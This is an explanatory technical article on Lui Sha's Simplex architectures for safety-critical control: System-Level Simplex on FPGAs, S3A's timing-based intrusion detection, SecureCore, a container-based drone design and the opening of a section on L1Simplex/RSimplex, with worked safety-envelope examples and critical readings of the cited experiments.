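# Lui Sha's later Simplex architectures: System-Level Simplex, S3A and L1Simplex

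## The original Simplex architecture and the failures it left uncovered

The Simplex architecture is a design for cyber-physical systems, in which computers sense and control a physical system such as an aircraft, a pacemaker or a power plant. It uses two controllers for one machine. A capable controller that is too complicated to verify runs the machine in normal operation, and a simpler one that engineers can verify takes over when the machine approaches an unsafe state.

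Lui Sha is the computer scientist most closely associated with Simplex. He received his doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University in 1985, worked at the Software Engineering Institute until 1998 and then became a professor at the University of Illinois, according to the university's page *Lui Sha*. In his curriculum vitae, the University of Illinois' *College of Engineering Biographical Data* (2020), he calls Simplex "my next major invention" after a theory of scheduling for computers that must meet deadlines.

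Simplex was originally designed to make software upgrades safe. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe factories and defence systems that kept outdated software because a faulty change could stop production or cause a disaster. The standard protection was to run copies of one program on several computers and use the majority's output. This doesn't protect against a mistake in the program itself. It also makes upgrades difficult, because the old majority outvotes an improvement installed on only a minority of the computers, but once the majority is upgraded, a bug in the new version determines the output. Sha and colleagues proposed judging a new controller by its effect on the physical machine, so that two controllers could give different commands and both be acceptable.

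In their demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless something keeps correcting it. Audience members could rewrite the control software while it ran and insert any application-level bug they liked, and the pendulum still stayed up.

### Three parts and one control cycle

The plant is the physical system under control. The complex controller is the capable, unverified program that normally commands it, and the safety controller is the simple, verified one. Many papers call them the high-performance controller and the high-assurance controller. The decision module is verified logic that chooses which controller's command reaches the plant.

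These parts have to run in a particular order. Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, set it out for a system with a single processor. In each control cycle:

1. The safety controller runs first. It reads the sensors, computes a command and writes it into the actuator buffer, the memory from which the motors or valves take their orders.
2. The complex controller runs next and computes its own command.
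3. The decision module runs last. It checks whether the plant would remain safe under the complex controller's command. If so, it replaces the safety command in the buffer; if not, it leaves the safety command where it is.

A safe command is ready before the unverified code starts, so if the complex controller hangs or finishes late, the plant follows the safety command. The same arrangement handles late, missing and wrong commands, the three forms of what the later papers call software failure, and engineers don't need to know the cause. Once the plant has recovered, the decision module can return control to the complex controller.

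Complex controllers have changed since 1995. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) uses a neural network as the complex controller for a pendulum and a small rover, and treats the network as untrustworthy by definition.

### The safety envelope

The plant's safety depends on the decision module checking that the plant's state is inside the safety envelope, which is the set of states from which the safety controller is certain to keep the plant within its limits. Checking only whether the plant is currently within its limits would not be enough, because it could be moving too fast to stop in time.

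For a plant with linear dynamics, engineers can compute such a set exactly. Let x be the list of numbers that describes the plant's state, for instance its position and velocity, measured from the point where it should come to rest. If the plant obeys x′ = Ax + Bu, where x′ is the rate of change of x and u is the command, and the safety controller always commands u = Kx, then the two together obey

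x′ = Mx, with M = A + BK.

Suppose the safety controller is stable, so that every motion dies away. Then for any positive-definite matrix Q (one for which xᵀQx is above zero whenever x is not zero) there is a positive-definite matrix P that solves

PM + MᵀP = −Q.

The quantity xᵀPx now decreases everywhere except at x = 0, because its rate of change is xᵀ(PM + MᵀP)x, which equals −xᵀQx. A state that starts with xᵀPx ≤ 1 therefore stays within that bound for as long as the safety controller is in charge. The set of states within the bound is an ellipse in two dimensions and an ellipsoid in more.

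The ellipsoid also has to fit inside the plant's limits. Each limit can be written as aᵀx ≤ 1, where a is a fixed list of numbers. The largest value of aᵀx in the ellipsoid is the square root of aᵀP⁻¹a, so the whole ellipsoid satisfies the limit exactly when aᵀP⁻¹a ≤ 1. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) credit this test to work by Seto and Sha in 1999. An optimisation program can search for K and P together. Abdi and colleagues note that engineers have used the method for manoeuvres as complicated as the automated landing of an F-16 fighter.

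A small example shows the test at work. Take a plant with position p and velocity v which, under its safety controller, obeys p′ = v and v′ = −p − v. The matrix M then has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, −1). Choose Q to be the identity matrix. The solution P has the rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), which makes the test quantity

xᵀPx = 1.5p² + pv + v².

If the position limits are −1 and +1, aᵀP⁻¹a is 0.8 for both, so the ellipse stays within the limits. Its farthest point is at position 0.89.

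The decision to switch depends on velocity as well as position. At position 0.8 with velocity −0.5, the plant is moving back towards the centre and the test quantity is 0.81, inside the envelope. At the same position with velocity +0.5, the plant is moving towards the limit and the test quantity is 1.61, well outside the envelope.

The second state is less dangerous than its score of 1.61 suggests. If the safety controller took over there, the plant would coast to a position of about 0.91, short of the limit of 1, and then return. The test is stricter than necessary partly because the ellipse is smaller than it needs to be. The designer could enlarge it to xᵀPx = 1.25 before it touched the limit, but the second state would still be outside. The test is also strict because the true set of recoverable states is not an ellipse, so any ellipse that fits inside it excludes some states from which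 the plant could recover.

The decision module samples the plant's state only once per cycle, and the state keeps changing between samples. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common remedy, which is to shrink the envelope by a further margin based on how fast the state can change and how long a cycle lasts.

These errors are on the safe side, but they reduce performance because the safety controller replaces the complex controller earlier than necessary. Abdi and colleagues describe a less cautious check, which predicts the plant's states if the complex controller ran for one more interval and the safety controller ran from then on. The check refuses the complex controller only if one of those states would break a limit. For an inverted pendulum with limited motor force, *Real time reachability for verified simplex design* reports a verified region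 more than twice as large as the earlier method gave. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) start from the same problem, that a fixed ellipsoid makes the decision module switch too soon when the plant is nonlinear.

### What the guarantee takes for granted

A plant that starts inside the envelope provably stays within its limits if four premises hold, but each of them can fail in a real machine.

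The safety controller and the decision module must execute correctly. This requires verifying their code and also ensuring that it runs. Abdi and colleagues state that both components must execute in every control cycle.

The plant must still behave as the model predicts, because the matrix P comes from M, and M describes the plant as it was when the engineers measured it.

The monitored limits must include everything that can do harm. Sha and colleagues call states that bring damage or injury "mishap states" and define a safety specification as a condition that excludes them. Somebody has to write that condition and could miss a limit. In the example above, the ellipse extends to a velocity of about 1.1. If a velocity above 1 would break the machine and nobody had listed that limit, the decision module would let the complex controller exceed it.

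Finally, the sensors and actuators must work. If a position reading is false, the decision module applies a correct test to the wrong state, and a stuck valve does not respond even to correct commands. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes a laboratory where a camera system located small cars for their controllers. The sensor input was unreliable, and the cars sometimes collided. In Crenshaw's redesign, the camera system reported a confidence level for each location, so that a car could stop when its location was in doubt.

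### Three failures and the architectures that answer them

The original Simplex works only if its verified parts keep running, which an operating system crash can prevent. Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2012) point out in *S3A* that early Simplex designs placed all three parts in application software, so complete safety also depended on the operating system and any middleware working correctly. When the operating system stops, the safety controller stops too, leaving the plant with the last command it received. A faulty processor has the same effect. In April 2009, Stanley Bak, Deepti Chivukula, Olugbemiga Adekunle, Mu Sun, Marco Caccamo and Sha addressed this problem in *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*. Their System-Level Simplex moves the safety controller and decision module to separate hardware.

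How well the original design protects against an intruder depends on how much of the system the intruder controls. Malicious code that controls only the complex controller can only issue bad commands, which the design already handles. An intruder with administrative control of the whole computer can also stop or rewrite the safety controller and the decision module, so the assumption that they run correctly fails again.

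The 1995 work included a partial defence against intruders. Besides the single-computer demonstration, Sha and colleagues built a version with three computers, in which one controls the plant while the other two monitor the plant's behaviour and can vote to replace the first. That version tolerated an intruder with full privileges on one machine, but this was not guaranteed if the intruder reached a second, which seems a real possibility when the computers are alike. The Secure System Simplex Architecture, or S3A, keeps the hardware separation of 2009 and adds a way to detect an intruder by how long the control program runs. Sibin Mohan, Bak, Emiliano Betti, Heechul Yun, Sha and Caccamo described it in 2012, with a conference version in 2013. They were responding to Stuxnet, a worm that had reprogrammed industrial controllers and damaged the equipment they ran.

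Physical damage to the plant can leave the computers working but make the safety controller's model inaccurate. Wang and colleagues give the example of a pendulum cart with damaged wheels, which roll with more friction than the model assumes. The small plant analysed earlier shows the possible effect. At position −0.6 and velocity 1.0, its test quantity is 0.94, so the state is inside the envelope and the safety controller should be able to keep the plant within its limits. Suppose damage removes the damping, so that v′ = −p − v becomes v′ = −p. Under the same safety controller, the plant now swings to a position of about 1.17 and exceeds its limit, even though all the software has run as intended. Separate hardware would not help, because it would run the same outdated calculation.

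Xiaofeng Wang, Naira Hovakimyan and Sha addressed this with L1Simplex in 2013 and its successor RSimplex in 2018, which aim to keep the plant safe when its dynamics change. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) distinguishes them by the model errors they can tolerate, linear ones for L1Simplex and nonlinear ones for RSimplex. Neither handles every physical fault, and the RSimplex paper explicitly assumes that no sensor or actuator fails.

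These designs often go under Sha's name, but they were joint work, and others led several of them. Sha is the first author of the 1995 report, the last of six on System-Level Simplex, the fifth of six on S3A and the last of three on RSimplex. Bak also developed System-Level Simplex in a master's thesis, *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety* (2009). The thesis applied model checking, an automated search through a design's possible behaviours, to the decision module in an industrial case study.

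## System-Level Simplex: moving the safety controller to separate hardware

System-Level Simplex keeps the complex controller on an ordinary microprocessor with its operating system. It moves the safety controller and the decision module to a separate chip, a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), whose digital circuits engineers configure after manufacture. The FPGA sits between the microprocessor and the plant, so every command passes through it before reaching a motor or valve.

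Bak and colleagues call this guarantee fail-operational, which means that the machine keeps working after a fault instead of shutting down. Many machines have no safe "off" state. An inverted pendulum falls over when its motor stops, and a patient who depends on a pacemaker needs the next heartbeat even if the software fails.

### A reading, a command and a crash

A later prototype shows how data moves through this arrangement. Mohan and colleagues built it for S3A and kept the 2009 division between microprocessor and FPGA. Their plant was a pendulum mounted on a cart that ran along a track. The complex controller ran 50 times a second on a computer with the Linux operating system, and the FPGA was connected to that computer's PCIe bus, the link that personal computers use for expansion cards. Data took the following route:

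1. An interface on the FPGA read the pendulum's angle and the cart's position. It wrote the values to memory that the complex controller could read and also to memory for the safety controller and decision module.
2. The complex controller fetched the reading over the bus, computed a motor command and wrote it into memory on the FPGA.
3. The safety controller, running on the FPGA, computed a command of its own.
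4. The decision module examined the plant's state and both commands, and chose one.
5. The interface turned the chosen command into a voltage for the motor.

The computer had no direct connection to the motor, so a bug could corrupt its commands but couldn't bypass the decision module. The pendulum kit was designed for a computer that reads the sensors directly, so Mohan and colleagues had to reroute the signals to the FPGA through a small microcontroller. They noticed no problems from the added delay, but they acknowledge that engineers need to design a system with the architecture in mind, which makes it hard to add to machines already in service.

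If the operating system crashes, the complex controller stops writing commands, and its last command stays in the FPGA's memory. The FPGA doesn't run that operating system, so it keeps reading the sensors, computing safety commands and checking the envelope.

The small plant from the previous section can show what happens next. Let the command set the plant's acceleration, so that v′ = u and the safety controller's command is u = −p − v. At the moment of the crash the plant is at rest at position 0.2, and the complex controller's last command is 0.3. If that command stays in force, then after t seconds

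p = 0.2 + 0.15t² and v = 0.3t.

If all three parts of Simplex run on the crashed computer, the command never changes, and the plant passes its limit of 1 after 2.3 seconds. If the decision module runs on an FPGA, the safety controller takes over when the test quantity 1.5p² + pv + v² reaches 1. This happens after about 1.6 seconds, at position 0.58, and the plant coasts to about 0.70 before it returns.

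In this example, the decision module detects the crash only through the plant's motion. It could react sooner if it also checked that new commands were arriving. S3A adds a timing monitor to this hardware that does a similar check.

### What separation covers

System-Level Simplex's advantage over the original design depends on which component fails. In the table below, middleware means software that connects applications to each other and to the operating system.

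| What fails | All three parts on one computer | Safety controller and decision module on an FPGA |
|---|---|---|
| Complex controller | Covered | Covered |
| Middleware | Not covered | Covered |
| Operating system | Not covered | Covered |
| Microprocessor | Not covered | Covered |
| Sensors or actuators | Not covered | Not covered |
| A power supply that feeds everything | Not covered | Not covered |
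| Design of the safety controller or decision module | Not covered | Not covered |

Separation protects the safety controller from faults in the middle three software and hardware layers because it no longer depends on them. It doesn't protect against faults in components that both controllers still use, so a false sensor reading or a dead motor is as dangerous as it was in the original design. Designers can give each chip its own power supply, but the motor still needs a power supply too.

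### From a description to a circuit, and the tests

Putting verified logic on an FPGA requires turning the design into a circuit, which can introduce new mistakes. Bak and colleagues automated much of this work. Their process describes the system in AADL, a standard language for specifying an embedded system's hardware and software components and how they connect. It checks the description and then generates code in VHDL, a language that defines digital circuits. This avoids transcription errors, but the engineers then depend on the generator.

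They applied the process to an inverted pendulum and a cardiac pacemaker. On the pendulum, they introduced faults into the software controller and the operating system, and they report that the design withstood them. This is direct evidence for two of the layers in the table. Their summary of the tests names no microprocessor faults, so their claim about the microprocessor rests mainly on the FPGA's ability to work without it.

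In the pacemaker study, Bak and colleagues compared the safety guarantees of their design with those of a previous-generation pacemaker. Such a comparison can show which failures a design should survive, but it is weaker evidence than making the device fail and observing the result.

Bak's master's thesis applied the architecture to an industrial case, and its listed subjects include John Deere, the maker of farm machinery. The hard part was the decision module, because an engineer can write a plausible rule for switching controllers and still miss a combination of speed, position and timing that the rule handles badly. Bak used model checking to help create the switching logic and to verify it, then generated verified VHDL from the result. A model checker is useful during design because it can produce the sequence of events that leads to an unsafe state, so the engineer can change the rule.

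Bak continued this work in his doctorate, which Caccamo supervised, with Sha on the committee. His thesis, *Verifiable COTS-based cyber-physical systems* (Bak, 2013), considers groups of machines, such as fleets of autonomous farm vehicles. A filter on high-level commands keeps the group safe if each vehicle's low-level controller behaves as assumed. A method based on Simplex ensures that it does, even if the vehicle's control software has bugs.

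### Trust in the FPGA

One objection to System-Level Simplex is that engineers must trust the FPGA instead of the operating system, with no backup if the FPGA's logic is wrong. Every command also passes through the FPGA, so if it breaks, it can cut the plant off from a complex controller that is working correctly.

Mohan and colleagues raise the first part of this objection themselves and accept that the FPGA's implementation has to be correct. They reply that the FPGA has a much smaller job. It only needs to keep the plant safe, while the complex controller does the useful work, so engineers will upgrade the complex controller and leave the safety logic alone. Nobody should be able to reconfigure the FPGA while the machine is running. For a finished product, they suggest a chip with fixed circuits or an FPGA with its programmability turned off.

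Moving the safety controller to separate hardware works well against software bugs, because a small piece of logic that rarely changes can realistically be formally verified, while a general-purpose operating system mostly can't. It works less well when the machine itself changes. New route-planning software for a tractor leaves the safety logic untouched, but a much heavier load changes how the tractor accelerates and brakes. Engineers then need to check whether the old safety envelope is still valid, and may have to replace the safety logic.

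The FPGA also limits what the safety controller can compute. Mohan and colleagues note that FPGAs typically lack floating-point units, which handle numbers of widely varying size, because these units take up a lot of the chip. They think a bare-bones safety controller is unlikely to need them, but would use a trusted microcontroller instead if it did.

### The cost of a second processor

A second chip adds expense, weight and wiring. Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues (2018) nevertheless conclude in *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* that full isolation requires two separate boards. They explain that putting the safety controller on a spare core of a multicore processor, though it might seem cheaper, gives weaker protection because cores on most commercial chips share a lot of hardware. A fault in a core with the highest privileges may disturb the power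 and clock settings of the whole chip.

Their alternative uses one processor and a watchdog timer, a hardware countdown that restarts the computer unless the software resets it in time. If the verified tasks miss their deadline, the timer runs out and the computer reloads all its software from read-only storage. Caccamo, who had worked on System-Level Simplex, was a co-author, but Sha was not.

The difficulty is that nobody controls the plant during the restart. The actuators hold the last command they received, so every command has to be safe for one control cycle plus a possible restart. Let τc be the length of a control cycle, τr the restart time and I the set of states from which the design can keep the plant safe. For each state in I, the verified controller must have a command which, if the actuators hold it,

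- brings the plant to a state in I after τc, in case there is no fault;
- brings it to a state in I after τc + τr, in case there is one;
- keeps it within its limits for the whole of that time.

The decision module applies the same conditions to the complex controller's command before letting it through.

Restart time matters a great deal. Suppose the small plant is again at position 0.5, moving outwards at 0.5, and the last command before a crash is a braking command of −0.5. The plant stops after one second at position 0.75, which is a good time for the controller to resume. If the restart takes four seconds, the same command pushes the plant back past the opposite limit of −1 after about 3.6 seconds. A gentler command would allow more time, but Jagtap and colleagues acknowledge that a longer restart shrinks I and that for some plants I is empty. System-Level Simplex avoids this limit because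 its safety controller keeps running while the other processor restarts.

Abdi and colleagues try to make the restart so quick that the plant never misses a command. After a restart, the computer repeats whichever safety tasks the fault interrupted, and a scheduling analysis establishes whether all the tasks will still finish on time. In their example, three tasks need 1, 2 and 4 units of processor time in every 3, 8 and 22 units respectively. The processor can normally meet all the deadlines, but a single restart just before time 10 makes the third task miss its deadline at time 22. This happens even if the restart takes no time, because the processor has to repeat work it had partly done. The design therefore needs spare processor time as well as a fast restart. But Abdi Taghi Abad (2019) points out in the dissertation *Safety and Security of Cyber-Physical Systems* that the analysis doesn't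 become harder as the plant's dynamics become more complicated. Sha was not an author of the scheduling paper, but he sat on the dissertation committee.

Both restart designs depend on assumptions that System-Level Simplex does not need. They assume that a fault may stop the verified tasks but will never change their logic or output, even though those tasks share a processor with unverified code. Jagtap and colleagues also assume reliable hardware, so their design loses the protection against a faulty microprocessor. The computer must also work long enough after each restart to issue at least one good command, so restarting does not help if the operating system crashes again immediately every time.

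These assumptions are hard to justify when the system may be attacked, and Abdi Taghi Abad says that the two designs lose their guarantees under attack. The dissertation presents a separate method for that case. At intervals, the computer enters a protected state, either by restarting or by using security features built into some processors, and checks the plant while in that state. It calculates each interval to be too short for an intruder with full control of the software to cause damage before the next check.

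Nesti and colleagues, a group in Pisa that did not include Sha, avoid both the second board and the restarts by using a hypervisor. This is a layer of software that runs directly on the hardware and divides it among virtual machines. One virtual machine runs Linux and a neural network. The other runs the safe controller and the safety monitor, and it alone handles the sensors and actuators. The hypervisor reserves parts of the cache and a share of memory bandwidth for each virtual machine, so heavy work by the neural network shouldn't delay the safe controller. The hypervisor can also shut down a virtual machine that behaves abnormally and restore a trusted backup.

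The main reason Nesti and colleagues give for this arrangement is that it suits small robots that can't carry two computers. If Linux crashes, the safe controller should keep running, much as it would on an FPGA. But the hypervisor and any operating system beneath the safe controller now have to be correct, and both virtual machines depend on one physical chip. In the pendulum and rover experiments, the fallback handled unsafe behaviour by the neural networks. This is evidence that the switching between controllers works, but it tests the isolation much less severely than a fault in the hypervisor or the chip would.

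## S3A: detecting an intruder by how long the control program runs

Stuxnet, the worm that prompted S3A, sabotaged machinery by changing the speed of electric motors. The security company Symantec analysed its code and found that the worm looked for motor drives running between 807 and 1210 Hz. Over months, it changed their frequency for short intervals to 1410 Hz, then 2 Hz, then 1064 Hz. It also hid its changes, so the plant's engineers saw normal readings.

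Mohan and colleagues assume that malicious code is already running on the control computer, rather than trying to keep it out. They designed S3A to detect the intrusion quickly and to keep the plant safe even if the intrusion goes undetected. The FPGA and the safety envelope that protect the plant come from System-Level Simplex, and S3A adds the detection.

Earlier Simplex designs could detect an intruder only through the plant's behaviour. But an intruder who is copying data, or waiting for a better moment to attack, may not disturb the plant. Mohan and colleagues therefore widened the definition of a "correct state" to include the computer's state as well as the plant's. If the control program takes an unusual amount of time to run, S3A hands control to the safety controller, even if the plant is still well inside its envelope.

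### A timing model on the FPGA

S3A uses a timing side channel, the control program's running time, to detect intruders. Attackers more often use such channels to steal secrets from a program.

Control programs suit the method because they tend to be simple. They run at fixed intervals, they have few branches, and the length of their loops is known in advance. Engineers already measure their running times to make sure they meet their deadlines. Any code an intruder adds takes time to run. Mohan and colleagues name a 2010 design by Zimmer and others, including Mohan, as the closest earlier work. It checked programs against their longest expected running time, but an intruder with administrative control could bypass the checks, so S3A moves them to the FPGA.

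The computer sends the FPGA a short message when the control task starts and another when it ends. It also sends messages regularly during the idle task, which is what the processor runs when it has nothing else to do. On the FPGA, a state machine, a circuit that steps through a fixed set of conditions, compares the messages with three timers:

- one measures how long the control task runs;
- one measures the period from one start of the control task to the next;
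- one measures the gaps between messages from the idle task.

Each timer has a minimum wait m and an allowance a, and the FPGA accepts a message that arrives after a time t only if

m ≤ t ≤ m + a.

For the control task in the prototype, m was 4.6 microseconds (µs) and a was about 1.1 µs. If the end message arrives at 5.0 µs, the state machine moves on to the idle task. A message at 4.2 µs is too early, which could mean that someone has replaced the control code with something shorter. If 5.7 µs pass without a message, the FPGA stops waiting and the safety controller takes over. The safety controller also takes over if a message arrives out of order.

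The idle task matters because an intruder could have worked in the processor's free time without interfering with the control task. The prototype's control task ran 50 times a second, starting every 20,000 µs and finishing about 5 µs later, so the processor was free for more than 99.9% of the time.

### What the prototype measured

Mohan and colleagues measured the control function's running time on the prototype from the previous section, which used a Quanser pendulum and a Xilinx FPGA. To find the normal range, they ran the function up to a million times in a row. In a series of 100,000 runs, most took between 13,070 and 14,660 processor cycles, a spread of about 0.6 µs. They give the normal time as 4.8 to 5.4 µs. The time that messages took to cross the bus to the FPGA varied by about another 0.6 µs, so they set a wider accepted window of 4.6 to 5.7 µs.

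Sending a message took only 0.05 µs of processor time, so a program could send several in each cycle, which would leave an intruder less time between checks.

In these results, S3A is supposed to detect a change of 0.6 µs in running time and to act after at most 5.7 µs. The 2012 abstract blurs the difference between these figures by stating that S3A can "detect an intrusion within 0.6 µs", and Mohan and colleagues repeat this in the 2013 version.

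The sensitivity of 0.6 µs is only approximate, because it depends on how long a run would normally take. A run that normally takes 4.8 µs could grow by almost 0.9 µs before the FPGA flagged it, whereas one that normally takes 5.4 µs could grow by only 0.3 µs. Most normal runs were near the fast end of the range, so the typical margin was probably larger than 0.6 µs.

For comparison, Mohan and colleagues measured how long the decision module needed to detect an attack from the pendulum's motion alone. They sent the motor the maximum voltage in the direction that would topple the pendulum fastest. According to the text of both versions, detection took five control cycles, or 100 milliseconds, which is consistent with a cycle of 20 milliseconds. The table of results, however, lists 10,000 µs, which is only 10 milliseconds. The two figures give very different ratios:

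- 100,000 ÷ 5.7 is about 17,500;
- 10,000 ÷ 5.7 is about 1,750.

Mohan and colleagues conclude that detection by timing is "over four orders of magnitude" (more than 10,000 times) faster. Only the 100-millisecond figure supports this claim, and the table probably contains a misprint.

The safety controller also recovered the pendulum when detection took 100 milliseconds, so the faster detection was not necessary for recovery. Timing the control program is more useful against an intruder who leaves the plant alone, or who wears it out by moving it around within its safety envelope.

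### How much the tests prove

The "malicious code" in these experiments was a loop of arithmetic that Mohan and colleagues added to the control function. They ran it with limits of 1, 10 and 100 repetitions, and even the shortest version took the running time outside the normal band. The experiments show that S3A can detect extra work of that size, but they are little evidence that it would detect an intruder who is trying to stay hidden, because the loop was not designed to avoid detection.

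The conditions were also favourable. While the control task ran, Mohan and colleagues disabled interrupts, the signals that make a processor pause its work to deal with a device. They reserved one processor core for the task and switched off the core that shared its cache, a small, fast memory.

Some irregularity remained. Other software occasionally pushed the controller's data out of the cache, which added 500 to 900 cycles to a run. This effect disappeared on a processor with a more predictable cache. A few runs took much longer because the FPGA was competing with other devices for the bus, and these spikes vanished when the researchers removed the communication with the FPGA. In service, such a delay could look like an intrusion. Mohan and colleagues expect a purpose-built real-time system to limit the delays, but they don't report how often their prototype raised a false alarm.

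The evidence that the plant is protected is the same maximum-voltage test. Mohan and colleagues argue in the 2013 version that the test represents an intruder who has got past every timing check, and that the plant would still be safe. But the test covered only one command on one machine. The mathematical argument for the safety envelope is stronger because it covers any command the complex controller might send, provided that its assumptions about the plant and the sensors hold. The FPGA reads the sensors itself, so an intruder on the PC can't hide the pendulum's true position from it the way Stuxnet deceived the engineers.

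Mohan and colleagues acknowledge three main limits. One is that an intruder might imitate the normal timing, because the messages come from the computer that S3A is supposed to be checking. They suggest monitoring other signals, such as the number of instructions executed, and giving the FPGA direct access to that count so that the computer can't falsify it.

Programs with variable running times are harder to monitor because they need a wider window, which gives an intruder's code more time to run undetected. The program could report which branch it had taken, and the FPGA could then apply a narrower window for that branch. This would complicate the state machine, which engineers already had to tune by hand in the prototype.

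The last limit is that the decision module can't prevent harms it doesn't monitor. If nobody had listed the motor's frequency among the plant's limits, for example, the decision module would have let the Stuxnet worm's commands through. S3A would then depend on its timing checks to stop the attack that inspired it. Those checks would need some redesign, because Stuxnet reprogrammed a programmable logic controller, which is a specialised industrial computer. Mohan and colleagues expect such machines to need different side channels from a PC.

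### Following the program's path

Checking which instructions the program runs, as well as how long they take, makes imitation harder. *On-chip control flow integrity check for real time embedded systems* (Abad, Van Der Woude and colleagues, 2013) describes a way to check the instructions in hardware. Abad is the same Abdi Taghi Abad who worked on the restart designs, and Sha was the sixth of eight authors. A software tool works out from the compiled program which jumps between instructions are legitimate, and a hardware module checks the jumps as the program runs, with a predictable overhead.

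In the thesis *Dependable Cyber-Physical Systems through Control Flow Monitoring* (2013), which lists Sha as a contributor, Van Der Woude connected such a module to a LEON3 processor. When the module detected injected code, the system switched to a trusted Simplex controller. Injected code that ran for exactly the right time could pass S3A's timing check, but it would have to follow a legitimate path through the program to get past this module. The module might still miss an intruder who changed the program's data but not its path.

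### Programs that don't always take the same time

Yoon's (2017) dissertation, *Secure and Dependable Cyber-Physical System Architectures*, addresses the problem of variable running times. Sha supervised it and co-wrote all five papers it draws on. Of the designs in it, SecureCore is the most similar to S3A, but it replaces the FPGA with a second core on the same chip. A small hardware unit records when the control program passes marked points, and only the second core can read the record.

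SecureCore divides the program into blocks and learns how long each one normally takes. If e₁ to eₘ are the times from m normal runs, it estimates the probability density of a new time e as

f(e) = (1/m) × [K(e − e₁) + … + K(e − eₘ)],

where K is a narrow bell curve. The estimate is high near times that occurred often and close to zero where there were none. The monitor treats a run as malicious if the probability of a time in a small interval around e is below a threshold θ. A block may normally take either a short or a long time, depending on its input, and this method can flag a time in between that a simple minimum and maximum would allow. SecureCore also keeps separate estimates for the different paths through the program.

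Yoon tested SecureCore in a simulator. The test program combined a pendulum controller with a signal-processing routine that took one of three paths at random. The malicious code was a short loop that copied data.

| | θ = 0.01 | θ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, 440 added cycles | 81% | 55% |
| Missed, 720 added cycles | 55% | 12% |
| Missed, 1,000 added cycles | 12% | 0% |
| False alarms in normal runs | 1 in 1,024 | 7 in 1,015 |

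False alarms are frequent because the controller runs every 10 milliseconds. At that rate, 7 in 1,015 cycles is about one every 1.5 seconds. Even the stricter threshold, θ = 0.01, would give about one every ten seconds, although that estimate rests on a single false alarm. A false alarm doesn't endanger the plant, but it brings in the less capable controller unnecessarily. In one test, Yoon had to keep the detector off at the start so that a false alarm wouldn't trigger the safety controller before the attack did.

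In that test the attack began after about 6.9 seconds, and SecureCore detected it almost at once. Checks on the pendulum's state alone did not detect it until about 9.5 seconds. Yoon used the 720-cycle loop with θ = 0.01. That combination missed 55% of individual executions, but the monitor gets another chance each time the malicious code runs. If the misses were independent, it would miss five executions in a row only about 5% of the time.

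Other chapters cover methods that detect an intruder by different signs, including unusual patterns of memory access and operating system requests. The Information Trust Institute's *Behavior-Based Zero-Day Intrusion Detection for Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems* describes a project by Mohan and Sha on the same general idea, funded by the US National Science Foundation.

### A drone that withstands denial of service

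A denial-of-service attack uses up a shared resource so that other programs can't get enough of it. This is especially dangerous if the safety controller runs on the same computer as the intruder, because the attack can delay the controller's commands until they are useless, even if they are correct.

Sha's group studied the problem on drones. The University of Illinois' *Attack-Resilient Simplex (ARSimplex) Architecture for Autopilot System* describes how a drone developed by Yoon, Bo Liu, Hovakimyan and Sha keeps flying after an attack kills its flight controller. That design used a virtual machine. In *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018), Chen, Feng, Sha and two others considered virtual machines too slow for tight control of resources and used a container instead. A container isolates a program but shares the main operating system's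 kernel, the core that manages the hardware.

The quadcopter carried a Raspberry Pi 3, a small four-core computer. The complex controller ran in a container that could use only one core, while the safety controller ran outside the container at a higher priority. MemGuard, a tool that Sha and others had published in 2013, limited how fast each core could access memory. The container received sensor readings over an internal network connection with capped traffic. A monitor switched to the safety controller if motor commands stopped arriving or the drone tilted too far from its intended angle.

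Chen and colleagues attacked the drone in flight:

- When a program in the container flooded the memory, the drone drifted and crashed soon afterwards if MemGuard was off. With MemGuard on, it wobbled briefly and recovered.
- When a program flooded the network connection, the drone flew in widening circles until the tilt rule triggered the safety controller, which steadied it.
- When they shut down the complex controller, the monitor noticed the missing commands and the safety controller took over.

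The memory test is the most informative because it compares the same attack with and without the defence. In the network test, the traffic cap alone did not keep the drone steady, and the Simplex switch allowed it to recover. Chen and colleagues show the drone's path in each case but give no success rate over repeated flights.

They also compared how much processor time containers and virtual machines used. With one container running, the four cores were idle 95% to 99% of the time, almost the same as with none. With one virtual machine, they were idle 77% to 86% of the time. But the virtual machine had to emulate a different processor, which probably made it slower than one that used the hardware directly.

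The container design is lighter and cheaper than S3A because it needs no FPGA, but unlike S3A, it doesn't protect against an intruder who controls the whole computer. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker can't escape from the container and that the operating system outside it has been verified. Their prototype ran on ordinary Linux, because they knew of no autopilot hardware that worked with a verified operating system.

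## L1Simplex and RSimplex: staying safe when the plant itself changes

The mathematics of the safety envelope shows how damage can invalidate it. Let the damaged plant obey

x′ = Ax + Bu + f(x, t),

where A and B still describe the undamaged plant and f stands for everything the model leaves out, including the effects of damage. Under the safety controller u = Kx, the test quantity xᵀPx changes at the rate

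−xᵀQx + 2xᵀPf.

The first term always lowers the test quantity, but the second can raise it. In the earlier example, losing the damping adds v to the plant's acceleration. At position −0.6 and velocity 1.0, the first term is −1.36 and the second is +1.40, so the test quantity rises, although the original calculation guaranteed that it would fall there.

Control engineers already had methods for damaged machines, but Wang and colleagues point out that these methods rely on working control software. *L1Simplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2013) combined such a method with Simplex by using an adaptive controller as the safety controller. RSimplex also covers nonlinear failures and adds a new way to monitor damage, a simpler alternative to the L1 controller and a condition that ensures the safety envelope isn't empty.

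Neither design needs to know f itself, but the engineers must know a limit on its size,

|f| ≤ l|x| + b,

with one pair of numbers l and b for the healthy plant and larger ones for the damaged plant. They must also know how sharply f can vary with the state. Several failures can follow one another, provided that there is a minimum time between them.

### How the L1 controller works

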